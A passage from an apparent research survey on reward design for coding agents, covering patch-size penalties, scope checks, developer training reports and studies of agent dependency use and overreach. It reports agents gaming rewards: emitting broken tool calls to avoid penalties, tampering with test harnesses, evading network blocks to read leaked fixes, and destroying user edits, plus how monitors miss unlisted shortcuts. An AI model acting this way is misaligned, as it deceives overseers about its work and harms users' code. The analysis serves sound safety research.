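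Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the share of correct Python repairs from 91.2% to 88.8%, and the share of small ones from 81.6% to 77.9%. The penalty also had a drawback that is not visible in first-attempt results. When the smaller 3-billion-parameter model had ten tries at each Python bug, it found at least one correct repair for 86.5% of the bugs before training, 88.4% after training on correctness alone, and 81.1% after training with the size penalty. The penalty seems to have reduced the variety of repairs the model tries.

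### Multiplying size by success

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, moved closer to ordinary development. They took changes from merged pull requests in Rust projects, had language models rewrite the original functions, and asked other models to make the change that the pull request had made. Open-weight models tended to edit more when another model had written the code. For each edit, the reward in training was

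R = 1 / (1 + 0.33 · D_model / D_developer) × (0.2 · builds + 0.4 · old tests passed + 0.4 · new tests passed)

D is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). The developer's edit to the function gives an estimate of the size of the task. "Builds" is 1 if the code builds and 0 if it doesn't. The other two terms are the share of old tests passed and the share of new tests passed, where old tests are those that already passed before the edit and new tests are those that did not.

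After training on 355 tasks, Olmo3 7B made much smaller edits. Zhong and colleagues score the size of each edit from 0, for the smallest among seven editors on that task, to 1, for the largest. On functions written by Qwen3.5 35B, the average score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. On functions written by Olmo3 7B, the share that passed fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. Unlike the instruction that Zhu and colleagues gave to stronger models, a stricter prompt did not reliably shrink Olmo3 7B's edits.

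Part of the reduction comes from the 19.94% of the trained model's outputs that changed nothing. The reward formula partly explains this. If the surrounding code still compiles, an unchanged function builds and passes the old tests, so the first factor is almost 1, the second is 0.6, and the reward is about 0.6. A perfect edit of the developer's size gets 1/1.33, or 0.75. If a failed attempt breaks the build and gets no reward, the model has to succeed more than 80% of the time for an attempt to have a higher expected reward than leaving the function unchanged, but Olmo3 7B passes all the tests about a fifth of the time.

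Zhong and colleagues checked for this problem, as few other groups did, by comparing the models on tasks that both the original and the trained version solved, which rules out unchanged functions. The average fell from 0.31 to 0.22 on Qwen's functions, so the model did learn to make smaller successful edits, but the reduction was less than in the headline result. In one failed case they read, the task was to replace the name `LexError` with `Reject` wherever the function used it. The original model did so, while the trained one kept the old return type and added an unrelated change. This is the kind of underreach expected from the helper in `dates.py`.

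### A heavier penalty for side effects

Jiang and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter models to merge edits into files. The first learned from a reward that penalizes side effects most heavily, and its accuracy rose from 65.1% to 93.8%. The second learned by imitating the correct files and reached 94.4%.

Side effects, meaning changes outside the target region, made up 36% of the classified errors of the model trained on the reward and 42% of the other model's. Jiang and colleagues caution that these shares do not establish that the reward reduced side effects. The percentages imply 38 such errors out of 105 for the reward-trained model and 38 out of 91 for the other, so the reward-trained model's share is lower only because it made more errors of other kinds. On 51 very long files it was less accurate (64.7% against 84.3%), and the percentages imply 14 side-effect errors against 7.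 This may be partly because the reward cannot fall below zero, so the model gains nothing by damaging ten lines instead of a hundred.

The reward-trained model scored 66.4% on a format that neither it nor the imitation-trained model had trained on, in which the edit is given as a standard diff. The imitation-trained model scored 47.9% and the untrained model 59.6%. The result for unfamiliar bugs was similar, and there too the imitation-trained model stayed close to its examples. Testers at the company also compared the reward-trained model with GLM-5, a much larger model, on 100 real development tasks. They accepted 91 of its merges and 88 of GLM-5's, with one person judging each case.

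### Three rewards for finding files

In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for naming the right files. The model searches a repository and passes a short list of files to a separate coding agent, which they did not train. The list guides the agent's search but does not limit what it may edit, so the experiment resembles the file check without testing it. It still shows how successive versions of a reward based on file names can go wrong.

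All three versions used an F-score, which combines precision (the share of listed files that are right) with recall (the share of right files that made the list). Theirs was

F = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

If four files are relevant, a list containing only two of them scores 0.83, while a list with all four and four irrelevant ones scores 0.56. Chen and colleagues preferred short lists because a wrong file clutters the agent's context, while the agent can usually find a missing one.

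The first version averaged the score for files with a similar one for line ranges, then divided the result by c/4 if c, the model's average number of tool calls per turn, was more than four. GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so the division changed which ones scored best. A rollout with a score of 0.8 and eight calls per turn earned 0.4, less than one with a score of 0.5 and four calls. The model's behaviour drifted more than three times as far from the original model's as in the second version. The coding agent solved slightly more tasks with the model's lists but used almost as many tokens as without them.

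For the second version, Chen and colleagues took the tool calls out of the reward, except that a rollout with no tool calls earned zero. Instead, they multiplied the advantage by √(c/4) when c was below 4. This reduced the drift, but the model's outputs grew to an average of about 2,000 tokens in the middle of training, and its file lists did not improve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the new scaling indirectly rewarded length.

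The third version dropped the line ranges. The coding agent's editing tool had never used them, and many of the relevant files had no line ranges to compare with, so the model lost reward on those files whatever it did. With this version the agent solved 27.0% of 500 tasks, up from 25.8% without any list, and used 19% fewer tokens on the tasks it solved. On the 96 tasks it solved both with and without a list, it used 15% fewer tokens with the list.

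The agent solved only six more tasks out of 500. The first version had reached the same 27.0%, so the later changes mainly saved effort. Recall fell from 0.486 in the first version to 0.435 in the third as precision rose, so the model found fewer of the relevant files. Chen and colleagues could see how much each version helped the coding agent because they measured its results separately from the reward.

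When choosing the target files, Chen and colleagues faced a problem similar to that of a developer who takes the allowed set from the human fix. They decided the files changed in that fix were too few, because solving a task often requires reading others. They added files that earlier agents had opened and then reasoned about in some depth, after another model filtered out irrelevant ones.

### Other ways to meet the measures

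| Study | In the reward | Measured outside the reward | Way to score well that the reward left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Tests, tokens changed beyond the known fix | Complexity, changed lines and syntax, general coding skill, Java bugs | Code or comments outside the counted tokens |
| *QiMeng-PRepair* | Tests, lines changed | Repair in a language not used in training, speed of generation | Long, dense lines |
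| Zhong and colleagues | Build and tests, characters and lines changed | Share of unchanged outputs, reading of failed cases | Returning the function unchanged |
| Jiang and colleagues | Wrong lines inside and outside the target | Long files, diff format, human acceptance | Very few, since the correct file is known |
| Chen and colleagues | Relevant files listed | Tasks solved and tokens used by a separate agent | Listing fewer files |

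Putting more code on each line is the most obvious way to lower a count of changed lines. Verilog and Python both allow three statements on one line, which counts as one changed line. After training with the size penalty, nearly all the correct Verilog repairs by the 7-billion-parameter model changed no more lines than the reference fix. This could be because the repairs were precise, as in the published example, or partly because the lines were longer. The main results of *QiMeng-PRepair* don't include a token count or complexity measure that would distinguish the two.

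Zhu and colleagues checked this better. Their measure counts tokens, so packing code onto fewer lines doesn't help the model, and the held-out complexity score would have risen if the model had put its logic into nested conditions. Comparisons of changed lines and of syntax trees ranked the four training methods in the same order as the excess did. Zhong and colleagues run a standard formatter on the code before they measure the edits, which also undoes most packing. However, nobody asked reviewers whether a model's patches became easier to read after training. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study judged the measure itself, and their agreement with it may weaken once a model has trained on it, a worry known as extremal Goodhart.

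The model could gain by returning the program unchanged only under the reward of Zhong and colleagues. In the other two repair experiments, the program the model receives always fails its tests, so returning it unchanged gets the same reward as any failed attempt.

The models wrote only one function or one file, so they mostly could not make changes elsewhere. How edits are counted still matters. Zhu and colleagues compare function bodies, so code that the model moves into a new helper above the function might not count. Zhong and colleagues allow new helpers but count them as added characters and lines. The excess measure also ignores comments, which is sensible for judging a repair, but in a repository a comment can turn off a type checker.

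### Why a single function is the easy case

Single-function repair tasks lack the conditions that made the import job go wrong. Each has a short correct answer that the model can usually find. In the import job, the in-scope fix passed less often than the pasted library, so the agent could gain by overreaching. The size measure also counts nearly everything the model can do, so it leaves few substitute hacks to discover, as did the penalty that covered every hack in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues.

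The right size for a patch in a repository is usually unknown. The excess measure needs a known smallest fix, and a request for a new export feature has none. A developer could use the human patch as an estimate, as Zhong and colleagues did, but they did so only for functions of 20 to 200 lines. Even in their tasks, a rename that the request requires can look like excess.

A reward for small patches can also conflict with the other checks. Suppose the agent can handle the awkward date formats with 30 lines of its own code, or add a date library with one line in the manifest, one import and one call. The size reward favours the library, while the dependency check favours the agent's own code. Combining them has an advantage, because the size measure would heavily penalise 900 pasted lines even though the manifest stays the same. Writing `timeout = 30` into the source would still add almost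 no penalty under either. No experiment has tested such a combination, so these predictions are based only on what the two rules count.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to cover all three scope checks together, or to have trained a coding agent on just one and counted the overreach that check misses. Jiang and colleagues' penalty for lines outside the target region is the closest to a file check, but it applies to a single file with a known correct result.

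Researchers could already run such an experiment by training two copies of one agent on the same repository tasks, one with the checks in its reward and one without, and comparing their patches. They would look for library code under new names, settings moved into source, imports of undeclared packages and unrelated changes in allowed files. They would compare the agents on these measurements rather than on the three counts, and people would judge the unclear cases. Companies that train coding agents on real repositories could have run something like this privately, since they already have the tasks, the patches and a reason to look.

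## What model developers report from their training runs

Companies that train coding agents publish some of what happens in their runs, usually in a few paragraphs of a new model's technical report. These accounts come from full-scale training, with agents that take dozens of actions per task. Most lack a comparison run, and developers describe only the exploits they found and repaired. None of the runs below trained on the three scope checks, but several used similar rules.

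### Rollouts that never reached the reward

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains its model, Composer, partly on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a cycle of about five hours, the company serves the model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and deploys it. The pipeline originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

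Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1 (invented numbers). On a task that the agent solves 20% of the time, an ordinary attempt averages −0.6, while an attempt discarded for a broken call receives no penalty. On a task it solves 80% of the time, an ordinary attempt averages +0.6, so a broken call gives up a likely reward. Discarded attempts produce no update, so training never reinforces them directly. But each penalty makes the ordinary actions on hard tasks less likely, which makes the broken call relatively more likely.

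A scope check could open the same gap. If the script that reads the manifest crashes on an unusual but valid file, and the pipeline drops every rollout in which a check crashed, the agent could add packages without a penalty by writing the manifest in that unusual form. The recorded count of new packages would then look low because it would leave out those rollouts.

Developers have to discard some rollouts, though, because training systems break. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes an early audit in which about 16% of rollouts contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. Repairs brought the error rate below 2%. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains one agent on several kinds of task at once, handles failures according to their cause. If a service breaks for reasons unrelated to the agent's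 ability, the rollout is left out of the update. If the agent runs out of time or steps on a coding task, the rollout stays in and earns 80% of the reward its patch would otherwise have earned. This should prevent Composer's trick as long as the agent can't cause the service failures itself.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer came from the edits it made. At one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues prefer Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid over-eager editing, so the early part of the shift may have been an improvement. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, however many questions the model asked. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with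 edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the share stabilized.

This is underreach in a live product. The three scope checks would create a similar incentive on tasks the agent rarely solves, because an agent that only asks a question keeps all three counts at zero. With the illustrative weights from the first section, that agent earns 0, while one that passes a hard task 10% of the time and always changes two files outside the allowed set earns −0.1 on average.

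Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when the agent doesn't do its job. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing, but less so for displaced overreach. One of Cursor's measures is whether the agent's edits remain in the codebase, and it rose by 2.28% in a comparison with the previous model. A pasted library that works would also remain and count as a success.

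They also mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score, but only as a general example of reward hacking, without measurements. Zhu and colleagues, who included a complexity score in a reward, did not report function splitting.

### New routes to leaked answers

When developers build a task from a merged pull request, the real fix is usually public, and an agent that finds it can pass the tests without working on the bug. Removing the project's later history blocks the most obvious way to find the fix, but agents in several training runs used others.

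The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents retrieved a project's history during the training of a coding model with 80 billion parameters. The developers had removed the project's links to its hosting site, along with its branches and tags, but agents found many new routes in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Some reconnected their local copy to the hosting site, and others fetched the history with ordinary download tools. The team judged a complete network ban unreasonable because agents need a connection to set up environments, read documentation and install packages. Instead, the system blocks any tool call that contains both a repository link and a word associated with network access, and tells the agent that the action is prohibited.

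The Qwen Team read through rollouts by hand and reports that the rule effectively eliminated the cheating. Outsiders can't check this, and a rule that matches text catches only cheating that contains the matched text. It would probably miss a case described in *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's report on its language models. An agent that had to repair a bug in a Python testing package installed a newer release of the package and read the fix from the installed source. The install request goes to a package registry and doesn't need a repository link. The Qwen Team had also kept the network open for legitimate activities that included installing packages.

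Xiaomi's developers isolated their containers from the network instead. They kept the third-party packages a project needs to build offline, and blocked access to published fixes and other package versions. They also deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal the answer. The repeated exploit search described earlier then uncovered many exploits that had not appeared in training.

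During the main run, a learned grader still checked for rollouts that relied on a leaked answer and set their reward to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of logged rollouts. With about 25,000 rollouts per training step, that could be up to 500 cases per step, not counting any the grader missed.

An agent trained without a network connection can't install new packages, so declaring one seldom helps it pass the tests. It has to use what is already in the container or write the code itself, whether or not the reward penalises new dependencies. Developers might then see almost no new packages in training and credit the dependency check. The agent's behaviour could change once it works for a user with an open connection, and nothing in training would have shown this. This follows from how the environments work, and no developer appears to have measured it.

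Zhang and colleagues report a case close to vendoring. In their feature-development tasks, the agent receives a specification and has to write code across several files. Agents recovered finished versions of the target code from a build directory, stray copies of the source, and package archives and caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of rollouts for these tasks and in 42.84% of the rollouts that earned a reward, so a rollout that recovered the code was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

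The recovered code was the feature the task asked for, so copying it was reward hacking, not overreach. But an agent would also avoid declaring a dependency this way, by searching a package cache for source code and putting it into the project. The case shows that agents can pick up this behaviour in an ordinary training run when it is rewarded. In an initial screening, another model had failed all eight attempts on more than 80% of the tasks. Copying probably helps most on hard tasks like these, where honest attempts seldom succeed.

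### A monitor that also measures the result

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team looked for shortcuts in the training rollouts of another model, Qwen-Turbo, after closing the leaks it already knew about. The overall pass rate was 60.0%. The most common shortcut was fitting the patch to the visible tests, which agents did in 30.0% of rollouts, and 51.6% of those passed. They tampered with the test harness in 8.3% of rollouts, and 41.5% of those passed. They retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3%, and 72.3% of those passed. The team concludes that closing the known leaks had reduced the advantage of several shortcuts, but the low pass rates could also arise if agents try shortcuts mainly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, which would make a useful shortcut look unhelpful.

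The team then added a monitor to training. It checks the log of each rollout, including commands, network requests, files opened and edited, and the final patch, against a list of suspicious patterns. Each pattern specifies what to look for, which leak it indicates and how to respond. A match lowers the reward for that behaviour. After each training interval, a language model reviews a sample of rollouts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Any new shortcut that recurs is added to the list for the next round.

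Unlike most developers, the team also reports a comparison run without the monitor. The table gives the share of tasks in three public benchmarks where the patch passed the tests. A success is *flagged* if it triggered the monitor and *clean* otherwise.

| Benchmark | Flagged successes, without and with monitor | Clean successes, without and with monitor | All successes, without and with monitor |
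|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 41.35% and 0.70% | 36.49% and 64.98% | 77.84% and 65.68% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 23.76% and 0.84% | 50.73% and 66.33% | 74.49% and 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.61% and 0.13% | 33.43% and 50.27% | 54.04% and 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% and 0.56% | 40.22% and 60.53% | 68.79% and 61.09% |

The last column is the sum of the other two, and it fell on all three benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. That model's clean rate dropped sharply late in training, even though the overall pass rate could stay high.

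The clean rate has a serious weakness because "clean" means only that the monitor raised no flag. The same monitor lowered the reward during training, which pushed the model away from the listed patterns. If the model had switched to a shortcut that wasn't on the list, those successes would count as clean. The comparison model never trained against the list, so its clean rate is easier to trust. Tu and Tu's results had the same problem.

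The gain would disappear only if about a third of the monitored model's clean successes came from unlisted shortcuts (1 − 40.22/60.53 ≈ 0.34). That seems unlikely, because the reviewer also reads successful rollouts that triggered no flag and would probably notice shortcuts that common. A smaller number of hidden shortcuts is quite possible. The measure may also understate the comparison model's clean successes, because a success counts as flagged even if the agent opened a suspicious page and then wrote its own fix.

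For scope checks, the equivalent of a clean success is a patch that passes the tests with all three counts at zero, even if it contains a pasted library. Regularly updating the list improves on a fixed rule, but the updates depend on what the reviewer looks for. The Qwen Team's reviewer searches for leaked answers, so it would probably not flag a pasted parser or a hard-coded time zone. A developer would need a held-out check to find overreach that has moved into forms the three counts miss.

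### Where developers use rules

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes six mechanical "behavior constraints" that apply to every rollout, whether or not it passes the tests. They penalize repeated text, garbled characters, tool calls with missing or wrong parameters, tool calls in the wrong part of the output, repeated calls to the same tool in one round, and too many parallel calls. None of them counts changed files, new packages or edited settings.

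A script can recognize almost every malformed call, so an agent has few ways to game a penalty for them other than making fewer calls. The Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2.6 runs both penalized the specific tokens that formed an invalid call. Zhang and colleagues first used a language model to grade office tasks, but it was too lenient towards invalid calls, which contributed to repeated collapses of the reward. They then strengthened the checks, shortened the rollouts, and immediately ended any rollout with a malformed call, giving it a reward of zero. Training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. Because they made several changes at once, the rule may not fully explain the stability, but in this case a strict rule was probably better than a lenient judge.

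The KwaiKAT Team trained a judge model, instead of writing rules, to detect problems that depend on context, such as skipping the relevant tests after a fix. It argues that an exhaustive set of rules would be complex, generalize poorly and could unfairly penalize valid exploration. The same argument applies to scope, because whether a changed file belongs in a patch also depends on context.

The team handles some questions of scope before reinforcement learning begins, when it selects rollouts as training examples. It scores them on criteria that include how small the patch is and how well it follows the repository's conventions. The agent can't adapt to this filter while producing the rollouts, because the team applies it only to finished ones. Filtering the examples was also the most successful remedy in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues.

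The KwaiKAT Team also prepares the tasks by applying in advance any dependency updates or configuration edits from the original developers' change that aren't part of the programming problem. This lets the agent concentrate on the code, and it means that a correct patch seldom needs to touch the manifest or the configuration. Adding the dependency and configuration checks to these tasks would cause few false alarms, but the agent would learn that such edits are almost always wrong. It might then avoid a necessary package update when a user runs it on an unprepared repository.

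Xiaomi's developers come closest to using a file check in the reward. For office and other general tasks, they score the agent on a list of yes-or-no criteria, including checks for unintended changes to unrelated files or databases. Scripts verify the criteria with definite answers, and a language model judges the rest. The developers also tested the criteria on adversarial solutions they had written, which only appeared to complete the task. They describe the checks as part of the task design and report no comparison that isolates the checks' effect on overreach.

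### A judge that favours smaller patches

The MiMo-V2.6 run handled scope with a trained grader for most of its coding tasks. The grader receives all 16 rollouts for a task together and ranks the ones that passed. It can read the repository and run tests. Its criteria include whether the patch is as small as the task allows, whether it has unintended effects outside the task, and whether it follows the codebase's conventions.

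The ranking then changes how strongly training reinforces each successful rollout. If two of four rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the grader gives the in-scope patch a quality factor of 1 and the overreaching one a factor of 0.5, their advantages become 0.5 and 0.25. The method scales these up to add up to 1 again, giving about +0.67 and +0.33. Training still reinforces the overreaching patch, but only half as strongly as the other, and the failures keep their −0.5. An agent therefore gains nothing by doing too little, because a patch that fails the tests always ranks below one that passes.

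Xiaomi's developers compared training with and without this grading on the smaller of their two models, using only coding tasks. Without it, rollouts grew rapidly longer, and the pass rate stopped improving as more rollouts hit the length limit. Separate audits examined patches from a maintainer's point of view. As training pushed them to pass more tests, models trained without the grader increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation, exposed more of the code to other programs than necessary, added branches for hypothetical compatibility problems, and changed configuration to suit the evaluation. Models trained with the grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request.

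This is the most direct evidence on scope in any of these accounts, and it supports the prediction that training on tests alone encourages overreach when overreach helps the agent pass. The evidence is only descriptive, though, since the developers give no figures for the audits and don't say who carried them out.

Of the habits the audits found, the three scope checks would reliably count only the configuration changes, and only in listed files. An agent can swallow an error or relax validation inside a file it is allowed to edit. These habits developed without any scope check pushing the agent towards them, so a developer who added the three checks to such a run might start with an agent that already overreaches mostly in ways the checks don't count.

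Grading took 12.7% of the reinforcement learning budget for the larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million, whereas the three scope checks would cost almost nothing. Models can also exploit a learned judge. Wong and colleagues found that hacks that fitted their judge's mistakes became more common. Xiaomi's grader may resist this better because it compares rollouts with one another and can run code, but the audits are the only evidence that its preferences match a maintainer's.

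### Rewarding an agent for leaving the user's work alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a reward for leaving the user's edits in place. OpenAI had observed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. For example, an agent might discard the user's changes to get back to a state it recognized. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits mid-rollout and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also created an evaluation that measures whether the model preserves such edits, and added instructions to its command-line tool so that the agent clarifies conflicts with the user before continuing.

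Unlike the three checks, this method uses a simulated user to create the tempting situation on purpose, so the agent meets it often enough to learn from it. In ordinary tasks, a scope check has an effect only when the agent happens to overreach.

The rule is also narrow enough that a script can check nearly everything it targets by comparing the user's lines before and after the rollout. In theory, the agent could still keep those lines and add code elsewhere that overrides them. It could also stop work at the first conflict, as Composer did when it asked questions instead of making risky edits, unless the reward for finishing the task outweighs the reward for leaving the user's lines alone.

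*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), citing OpenAI's system card, reports that later OpenAI models still took unauthorized destructive actions in internal simulations, at a rate of 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. These rates cover many kinds of destructive action and come from different models, so they don't measure how well the earlier reward worked.

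## How agents handle dependencies, configuration and scope in use

Outsiders seldom know which rewards trained a commercial coding agent, but they can study what the finished agent does. Researchers have counted the packages that agents add in public pull requests and set traps for agents on harmless tasks. None of these studies tested scope rewards, and most of the patterns they found have several possible causes.

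### Few new packages in pull requests

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* covers 26,760 GitHub pull requests from the public AIDev collection, written by Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Copilot and OpenAI Codex. All the repositories have more than 100 stars. The researchers used scripts to search the added lines for import statements and manifest entries. They ignored lock files, which also list the packages that other packages need.

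| Language | Pull requests | Import an external library | Add a new dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| Python | 7,190 | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| Go | 10,107 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 37.2% | 6.1% |
| All | 26,760 | 21.8% | 1.3% |

Agents often import outside libraries, but these are presumably packages that the project had already declared. Only 345 pull requests added packages. They added 2,128 in total, many of them in a few pull requests that set up whole new projects. Many of the added packages were test frameworks and developer tools.

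The 1.3% may be too low. Singla and colleagues studied 33,596 agent pull requests from the same collection, covering more languages, and found 53,277 dependency changes, 45% of them additions. That is about 24,000 new packages, 11 times as many as in the library study, from only a quarter more pull requests. The library study looked for added lines that begin with a space and then a plus sign, a format Git uses for merges. In an ordinary diff the plus sign comes first, so the study may have missed additions if some of the collection is in that format, though its researchers did check 100 diffs per language by hand. Singla and colleagues may instead have counted some packages more than once, for example when several commits in one pull request touch the same line.

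The library study has no human comparison, but Singla and colleagues included 6,618 pull requests by people. Their figures work out to about 4.5 new packages per human pull request and 0.7 per agent pull request. A few enormous pull requests could dominate these averages, and Singla and colleagues don't know whether people and agents were doing similar tasks. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they were. It compared merged pull requests from the same collection and found that agents' and people's differed substantially in the number of commits and moderately in the number of files touched.

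When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability in 2.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for people. In 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe one was already available. Agents introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. Developers therefore have a practical reason to penalize new manifest entries.

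### Why agents might add so few

An agent that adds no package either didn't need one or found another way to do the job. Only in the second case could it have shifted its overreach elsewhere, and the number of manifest entries is the same in both cases.

| Possible explanation | Evidence so far | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Popular projects already have the packages they need, or prefer to avoid new ones | Go developers tend to avoid outside packages, and Go's rate is low, but the rate for TypeScript is even lower | Rates for people and agents in the same repositories |
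| Agents mostly get tasks that need no new package | Agents add many packages when they set up new projects | People and agents working on the same issues |
| Agents have trouble installing packages | The library study suggests this, citing earlier work on agents and installation | The same agent with and without a working package manager |
| Training made agents cautious about packages | No direct evidence, since developers publish few details of their rewards | Two copies of a model, one trained with a dependency penalty |
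| Agents write the functionality themselves | Agents often rewrite functions that a repository already contains | A search of patches for code that does the work of a known package |

These explanations can overlap. An agent may write its own date parser because it can't install a library or because training has taught it to avoid editing the manifest. The library study did not establish whether agents "quietly reimplement functionality", because its scripts did not check what the new code does.

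For their benchmark, DepDec-Bench, Singla and colleagues plan to give an agent the same task in two versions of a repository, one with a suitable package already installed and one without. An agent that writes its own code only when the package is missing is reluctant to add packages, while one that writes its own code in both versions prefers its own code in general. The researchers also plan to vary the agent's tools, which would help separate reluctance from trouble with installation. Any reluctance they find could still come from the product's standing instructions instead of from a reward.

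### Rewriting what the repository already has

The most direct evidence on local rewriting concerns a repository's own functions, which the agent can call without declaring a dependency. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 chains of five tasks, built on five Python libraries. Each task asks for new functions, and the agent's code from earlier tasks stays in the repository. The researchers checked which of the existing functions called by a reference solution, from the library or from earlier tasks, the agent's code also called. They tested four models, each with two sets of tools, for a total of 3,000 task runs.

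Depending on the model and tools, agents called 49% to 76% of the library functions and 67% to 86% of the functions they had written earlier. They had nearly always read their own earlier functions during the same task, so failing to find them doesn't explain why they left some unused.

Ma and colleagues also counted rewrites, which they defined as cases where an agent did not call an existing function but did call at least 80% of the other functions that the original relies on. The share of chains containing a rewrite rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. This share can only rise, because a chain stays counted after its first rewrite. Pass rates hardly changed over the five tasks, so a reward based on tests alone would not have discouraged the duplication.

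None of the three scope checks discourages agents from using functions already in the repository. If agents duplicate those functions anyway, a patch that reimplements a package is weak evidence that a dependency penalty influenced the agent. The measure depends on which functions the reference solution uses, though, and an agent with a different but reasonable design could skip some of them.

A short reminder led one model, Qwen3.7-plus, to reuse more of its own code. When Ma and colleagues listed the names and behaviour of the agent's earlier functions and encouraged it to reuse them, it called 68% of them, compared with 30% when it got no information about its earlier work and 29% when it got the full source code. Only the list came with encouragement, so the higher rate could be due to the list, the encouragement or both.

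### A converter written instead of adopted

Writing code locally can also be a deliberate choice. Singla and Davis needed the converter for mathematical notation mentioned earlier because their accessibility tool had to put formulas stored in MathML, a web format, into Microsoft Office documents, which use a different format. They considered open-source converters, commercial products and running a document editor in the background. Some of these were plausible, but adopting one would have meant vetting it, sorting out its licence and adding a Java runtime to their servers.

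Singla and Davis asked Claude how many kinds of MathML element mattered (about 30) and whether each could be converted separately. Claude then wrote the converter and its tests in an hour, and the converter worked on their test cases on the first attempt. They warn that one success doesn't mean every converter should be written this way.

They count control over the code as a gain, along with removing unused features and the other packages a dependency brings in. In their larger experiment, with 180 pairs of repository and package, the original packages offered an average of 82 functions and other items to the programs that used them, while the local replacements offered fewer than six. One replacement for `nanoid`, the identifier generator, is about ten lines long.

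The main risk is that the project stops receiving corrections from the original package. Someone has to follow the package's later changes and decide which matter, which requires a record of what the local code replaced. The replacements also failed in ways that were hard to predict from the repository's calls to the package. One ordered pre-release version numbers incorrectly, and others returned objects that failed the program's type checks or did not fit the internals of a web framework. Singla and Davis consider the approach riskier for complex frameworks and security-sensitive logic, and recommend human review.

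In their case, the people who compared the options would also be responsible for the result, but a user who asked for a crash fix may never learn that there was a choice.

### Telling an agent to build or to import

Projects can state their preferences in an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, that the agent reads before each task. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla et al., 2026) describes a planned experiment on whether such instructions work. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex will work on five projects, such as a web server and a key-value store, in Python and JavaScript. Each project has five stages, and every stage includes at least one job that a well-known package could do.

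The main comparison has three conditions: no instruction file, a file that tells the agent to prefer existing libraries, and a file that tells it to prefer its own implementations. Another comparison tests whether a prohibition works better than a preference. One version of the file tells the agent to "prefer using an existing library for this", and the other forbids it from implementing the function itself.

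That prohibition does the opposite of the dependency check, which discourages packages. The nearest equivalent in the plan is a list of banned libraries, drawn from the five most downloaded packages for each job. An agent could get around the list by choosing the sixth most downloaded package, writing its own code or copying the source of a banned package. The planned measure wouldn't distinguish these responses because it records only whether the chosen library is on the list.

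The experiment also treats copied library source like a declared package, because a project can update both from the original. It counts code the model writes as the agent's own, however closely that code resembles a library. The script recognizes copied source partly by its directory structure, so it would probably classify a parser pasted into `importer.py` as the agent's own code. A researcher looking for displaced overreach would have to count declared packages, copied source and model-written substitutes separately.

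Lulla and colleagues also plan to measure how many of the new libraries an agent names in its reply to the user, which matters for scope because a user who learns about a package can object to it. They registered nine hypotheses and their planned analysis before collecting any data, so the paper has no results. They cite an earlier survey by Ong and Vikati, in which Claude Code built a custom solution in 12% of cases across 2,430 open-ended prompts. The libraries it recommended changed between model versions.

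### Traps on harmless tasks

Qu and colleagues measured overreach directly with OverEager-Gen, which generated their benchmark of 500 scenarios. Each scenario has a harmless request, a set of files, conditions for success and a set of *traps*, rules that each detect one specific action the user did not authorize. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory containing two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production credentials. The agent succeeds by deleting the junk files and triggers a trap if it deletes the credentials.

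Qu and colleagues started with 101 scenarios in 24 categories. Their program generated new ones by varying the wording of the request, the files, the distractions, the traps and how clearly the prompt marked the boundary. It accepted a new scenario only if the task could be done without triggering a trap, and if a scripted reckless agent triggered traps that a scripted cautious agent avoided. Of 505 candidates, 500 passed, and the other five were duplicates.

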